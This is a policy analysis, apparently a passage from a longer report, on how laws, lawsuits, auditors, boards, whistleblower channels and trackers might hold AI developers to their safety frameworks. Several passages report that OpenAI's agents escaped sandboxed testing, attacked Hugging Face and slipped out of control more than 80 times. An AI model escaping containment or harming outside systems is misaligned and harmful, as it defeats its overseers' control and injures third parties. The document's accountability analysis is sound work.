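Joint texts are often short, and Basu describes the one-page Accord as deliberately light-touch. Six competitors would have struggled to agree on a history of their failures, especially since some had kept their promises better than others. For instance, Anthropic and OpenAI might have accepted a sentence about late or missing safety frameworks, but xAI, whose framework was late, would have had reason to object.

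A short text is a good reason to leave out a full diagnosis of why an earlier pledge lapsed, but not to leave out any mention of that pledge. In September 2023, the White House mentioned the July commitments in a single clause. In 2026, companies could also have used their speeches, interviews and websites to cover anything that didn't fit in the text.

A company may also weaken a commitment in its own framework while improving its safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments by xAI and Google DeepMind had become weaker without a clear justification. It also acknowledges that a developer might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes, or drop a commitment because it proved badly designed. If the developer gives no reasons, outsiders can't easily tell these cases from a retreat on safety, and the uncertainty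 matters most when the change comes shortly before an important release.

Correcting an earlier gap may not require anyone to admit to it, because new monitoring or an audit under the Accord works equally well either way.

This defence is much weaker when competition caused the lapse. A developer can fix its own monitoring in private, but it can't remove the advantage a rival gains by proceeding. Removing that advantage requires a penalty that applies to all developers, and they are unlikely to agree on one without discussing why their earlier promises to stop did not last.

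## Which accountability mechanisms make pledges last

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has made it illegal for large developers to break their own safety frameworks, so the same penalty applies to several rivals at once. Lawsuits, audits, board votes, staff hotlines and volunteers who compare documents can also put pressure on a developer. These mechanisms differ in what triggers them, who acts and the consequences of a breach, and most of them have an obvious way to fail.

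### Laws that require an explanation

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a "material modification", publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

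The duty to explain is weaker than it sounds. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define a material modification, so the developer initially decides which changes count. The law also doesn't require a list of changes or specify what a justification must contain. A developer could weaken 40 commitments and justify them all with one sentence about progress in the science of testing. It could also loosen a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change on 31 March.

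A company risks more by breaking its framework than by changing it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The smallest company that counts as large under the law takes in that much in less than 18 hours. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a long breach might add up to several million dollars, but this is still small compared with the value of releasing a leading model months early. The bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, whose analysis also lists a new exemption for misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

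The law may also not cover some important models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's models with fewer than that. A developer's framework only has to cover its frontier models, so Anthropic may have no legal duty to apply one to most of its recent models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

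New York's RAISE Act now follows SB 53 closely, with a few differences. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to make rules and enforce the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore try to define what a material modification is. Large developers will share the cost of a new office in the department, but they will not choose its staff.

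New York's legislators also reduced the penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that they cut both maximums by nine-tenths, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

The most specific rule on explaining changes is in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must keep a change log that explains how and why they updated their framework, and send the full text to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary. A signatory that breaks its framework would owe a fine only if the European Commission found that it had infringed the act itself.

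| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Fines possible from August 2026 |
| When a framework changes | New text and justification published within 30 days | The same | Change log with reasons; full text to the AI Office within five business days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
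| Who acts | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |

No developer seems to have paid a penalty under any of these laws for breaking its framework. In the first known test of SB 53, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

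The office may become more active. That same month, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight programme (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). But in the few revisions that Zhu could compare, the duty to explain had no visible effect on what developers disclose.

### Compliance documents and voluntary pledges

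SB 53 requires each company to follow a document that the company itself writes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written separate documents for this purpose, so the legal force of a pledge depends heavily on which document the company puts it in.

OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The older Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

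OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the Preparedness Framework. The top tier for hacking ability in the compliance document describes much the same kind of model, but there OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It also says it may approve continued development when the risk is acceptable, which arguably implies that it would otherwise stop, but a court would have to infer that. If OpenAI had clearly broken its promise to halt work on Astra in August 2026, California's penalty for breaking a framework might well not have applied.

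The attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under SB 53, because the law defines one as a set of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and its newer document together describe its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. The attorney general could also cite SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which applies wherever the developer makes them. That ban could cover a voluntary pledge the company was already ignoring, but not one that it made sincerely and later withdrew.

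Events have tested at least one specific statement in the compliance document. OpenAI wrote that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing traffic. Two months later, its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face. That statement may be a better basis for a legal claim under SB 53 than the promise to halt. OpenAI could reply that the restrictions existed and failed, and that much of the document covers only models it has deployed to outsiders.

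Most of the commitments in OpenAI's compliance document are harder to break because they are loosely worded. OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts and applies safeguards "as appropriate". The company dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but the law has led it to list harmful manipulation among the risks in the compliance document. This is not yet a firm promise, because OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no capability levels for this risk.

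Anthropic made a similar split earlier. According to Williams and Freund, it had already published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations by the time they reviewed version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance text counts under SB 53, the law did not require Anthropic to publicly justify withdrawing its pause commitment, and the explanation it gave was voluntary.

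A pledge can gain force when a company moves it into a document it is legally bound to follow. Anthropic moved its security audit commitments into its compliance document without announcing the change. This was a failure of disclosure, but the company must legally keep those commitments for as long as they stay in the document.

### Liability for misleading statements

California has sued OpenAI over its public statements about safety, though not directly over a broken framework. Attorney General Bonta filed the case on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly misled people with assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The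 front page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

That makes it the closest thing so far to a case that rests on an AI safety pledge. The alleged assurances are mainly about what OpenAI was already doing, and such statements are easier to prove false than promises about the future. A company can make a promise honestly and later change its mind, but if it says it is monitoring its tests when it isn't, the statement is false when it is made.

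Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. The unfair competition law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. That is far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total could be much larger if the court counts each misled customer separately.

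OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the attack. Bonta's claims remain unproven, but the suit has already brought out information. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He still accuses the company of answering his subpoenas mostly with public material and heavily edited messages.

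Several other suits have less to do with pledges:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in September, as Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported. Its case rests on California's computer crime law and on a newer statute that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).
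- Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with cyberattacks by AI agents rather than with broken promises.
- A Hawaii resident asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* files the case under "litigation over safety commitments", but describes a claim about imminent danger to residents.

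Such cases can turn a promise into a legal obligation, as has happened in privacy law. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2012 the company accepted a binding order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. If California wins or settles, an order against OpenAI could work the same way. The company could no longer escape a commitment by editing its framework, because only the court could release it.

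Investors can also sue over safety claims. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders argued that the company had misled them about its safety record, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. The filing for Anthropic's share sale includes statements about the company's safety threshold. If a material statement in such a filing is misleading, investors who bought the shares can generally sue the company without showing that it meant to deceive them.

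Liability works best against specific claims. American courts often dismiss cases over vague corporate language, which they call puffery, because no reasonable person would rely on it. A developer takes a legal risk by promising to have outside testers examine every model, but very little by declaring safety to be its highest priority. Liability for false promises therefore also gives companies a reason to promise less.

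### Choosing and paying the auditor

An auditor can find broken promises that don't show up in a company's documents, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an auditor. Developers must explain how they use third parties to assess risks, and summarise how far outsiders were involved in evaluating each new frontier model. A company could comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. New York's bill originally required a third-party auditor, but that requirement was dropped, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

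When outside reviews happen, the developer usually selects the reviewer and decides what the reviewer can see. The White House Accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors. This is a serious weakness, because an auditor who displeases a client may lose the next contract.

A pollution-control experiment provides good evidence on this problem. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less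 likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

The same arrangement would be possible in AI, with developers paying into a common fund and a regulator assigning reviewers from an approved list. METR published unwelcome findings about Anthropic even though it depended on the company's cooperation, but METR is a nonprofit with a reputation to protect. A commercial auditor competing for six rich clients would have stronger reasons to please them.

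Outside review would be harder here than in Gujarat for two reasons. First, an instrument can measure chimney emissions, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Second, few organisations can do the work. Anthropic gives this as a reason for not promising broader outside review, and Williams and Freund reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. That seems right, because a reviewer can hardly build up a specialised staff if its only prospective clients might never hire it.

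An audit also has to reach someone who can act on it. Regulators could use even a confidential report if they received it automatically. If the report goes only to the company's board, any action depends on the directors.

### Boards and staff

Board approval is supposed to slow down managers who are under pressure to release a model, but it works only if the directors can refuse. In its compliance document, OpenAI promises to present material updates to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but does not say that either must approve them. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, and it approved the end of the pause commitment. Board approval is a limited check because directors may share the managers' view of what competition requires.

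A board committee has more force when the company has promised it to an outside party. Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 after the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, according to a POLITICO report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. OpenAI cannot revoke that promise the way it could revoke a line in its own framework. The state had unusual leverage to secure it because OpenAI needed approval to restructure. However, the committee didn't prevent the July attack.

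Employees often know about a broken pledge before outsiders do. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain staff who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Staff can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any who are accused in them.

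The bill's whistleblower protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices that monitoring is off may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis. If a company breaks a pledge that is only in its voluntary framework, an employee who reports it is protected only if they can connect the breach to a serious danger or a legal violation.

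Managers can also ignore concerns raised through a reporting channel. OpenAI reportedly ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of whistleblower reports, but the reports will be anonymized and combined, so the public will probably learn how often people complained but not which pledge was at risk.

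### Public trackers

Trackers such as METR and the Midas Project act when a document changes or a new model appears. They cannot demand evidence or impose penalties, and a developer loses only some of its reputation when they find a problem. But their work costs little and does not require the company's permission.

Trackers matter most for catching silent edits, because a company has less to gain from hiding a weakened promise if it expects someone to compare every version. If SB 53 were amended to require a marked-up comparison with each new framework, nobody would have to reconstruct the changes by hand.

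The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also shows how a tracker can support a stronger accountability mechanism. The small campaign group compared the text with the release and brought a possible violation to the attention of the press and the official who could enforce the law. That official has not brought a case over it. Trackers can raise questions, but someone else needs the power to compel answers, and the documents trackers read don't show breaches inside a research cluster.

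### A standards body modelled on finance

Demis Hassabis proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by its members' fees. FINRA writes rules for its members, can examine their records, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

FINRA is effective largely because of public law. A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join, so expulsion can end its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. An AI body without those features would be more like the Frontier Model Forum with testing laboratories than like FINRA. It could publish standards and test the models its members submitted, but a member that disliked a result could leave.

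A body with compulsory membership could apply the same penalty to every developer, which pause commitments have lacked. It could also assign and pay auditors, which would solve the problem of developers hiring their own. Competitors that agree among themselves to delay products may violate antitrust law, but a statute could exempt such agreements.

The proposed AI body's limited scope would be a problem. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his enormous fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business largely outside their authority. The AI body would test advanced models before release, which would have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during internal testing. It would also need authority over training and internal use, which companies are likely to resist more strongly than pre-release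 testing.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

Responsible Care is the best-studied cautionary example of an industry programme without penalties. The American chemical industry's trade association launched it in 1988, a few years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt principles and detailed codes on safety and pollution, but they reported on their own progress and faced no explicit sanctions for falling short.

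King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms, using 1987–1996 data on roughly 3,600 plants. Companies had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so the researchers could calculate how much each plant polluted compared with others of its size and sector. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and members then reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members.

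In a later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for differences between firms that joined the programme and firms that did not. They reached a harsher result, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent on average. One explanation is that the programme's reputation protected members from pressure to do more.

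The same two researchers found a very different effect on accidents, estimating that membership reduced them by more than two-thirds. An accident damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. This suggests that AI developers may be better at keeping voluntary promises to protect their own systems than promises that benefit everyone else.

From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, so it no longer relied on companies' own reports. But certification showed that a firm had suitable procedures, not that it polluted less, and the evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence that the original programme failed. The evidence is better for ISO 14001, an international environmental standard with outside certification. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied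 more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others. Outside certification can therefore help even when penalties are weak, though good companies may also be more likely to seek it.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep promises to police themselves. They used records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised to audit themselves and report violations. Facilities were more likely to keep that promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to keep it.

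This evidence suggests that voluntary promises work best when they supplement inspection. AI has little inspection so far, and nothing like the compulsory emissions reports that were needed to show that Responsible Care members were lagging, so an AI programme that failed as badly might appear successful for years.

The comparison is limited because the chemical studies covered thousands of plants making established products, while a handful of AI companies are building systems whose dangers change every few months. With so few companies, rivals can watch one another more easily, and one failure can embarrass them all. But the gains from getting ahead are probably much larger in AI, so there is little reason to expect AI developers to do better without sanctions than chemical firms did.

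### The argument for flexible goals

Some people who know these frameworks well think stricter pledges would make matters worse. Holden Karnofsky found at Anthropic that a rule with ruinous consequences put staff under pressure to conclude that it did not apply. Williams and Freund see a further advantage in goals that a company can miss without breaking its word. Anthropic can now report that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high and still carry on. They also think near-term goals show more about a company's plans than Anthropic's old promise to meet safety standards it had never defined.

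The compliance documents offer some support for this view. Once California attached a penalty to breaking a framework, the leading companies had a reason to keep the enforceable text cautious and put their more ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI's promise to halt development, for example, is in a document without clear legal force. Nobody has shown that the penalty caused this, and the companies also needed a text that complied with several laws. But heavier penalties would give them more reason to promise little.

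Williams and Freund acknowledge that flexible goals also have a weakness. Anthropic sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what readers may see, so it is "grading its own homework". They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. Responsible Care's members graded themselves and fell behind, which makes that worry more serious.

A developer can make some promises strict and others flexible. Targets for safeguards can stay adjustable, as long as outsiders can see each adjustment, because a developer can reasonably say that it does not know what protection a model will need in two years or what competitors will be doing by then. That uncertainty does not excuse a developer from publishing a report by a fixed date, giving an auditor access or listing every change to a framework. These promises are the best candidates for strict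 rules because keeping them takes few resources and does not put a developer behind its competitors.

That would make developers more candid than most are now, but it would not make anyone pause without a penalty that also applies to their competitors.

| Mechanism | Cause of lapse it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to justify changes | Developers can amend promises without explaining | Weak; disclosure has not visibly improved under SB 53 |
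| Penalty for breaking a framework | Gains from proceeding before safeguards are ready | Sound in theory; current American penalties are small and unused |
| Liability for misleading statements | Public assurances that do not match practice | Moderate in other industries; the AI cases are undecided |
| Auditors the company chooses and pays | Breaches that outsiders cannot see | Mixed; METR has been critical, but Gujarat's auditors misreported |
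| Auditors someone else assigns and pays | The same, plus the auditor's conflict of interest | Strong for pollution; untested in AI |
| Board approval | Managers' pressure to release | Weak; directors can share the managers' aims |
| Staff reporting channels | Breaches known only inside the company | Weak; managers can ignore reports |
| Public trackers | Silent edits | Good for finding changes, weak for reversing them |
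| Standards body with compulsory membership | Competition between developers | Indirect, from finance |
| Industry programme without sanctions | Competition, if members restrain themselves | Fairly strong evidence of failure on pollution; better results on accidents |
| Flexible public goals with regular reports | Promises made before the cost was known; pressure to deny danger | Early and limited, mostly from Anthropic |
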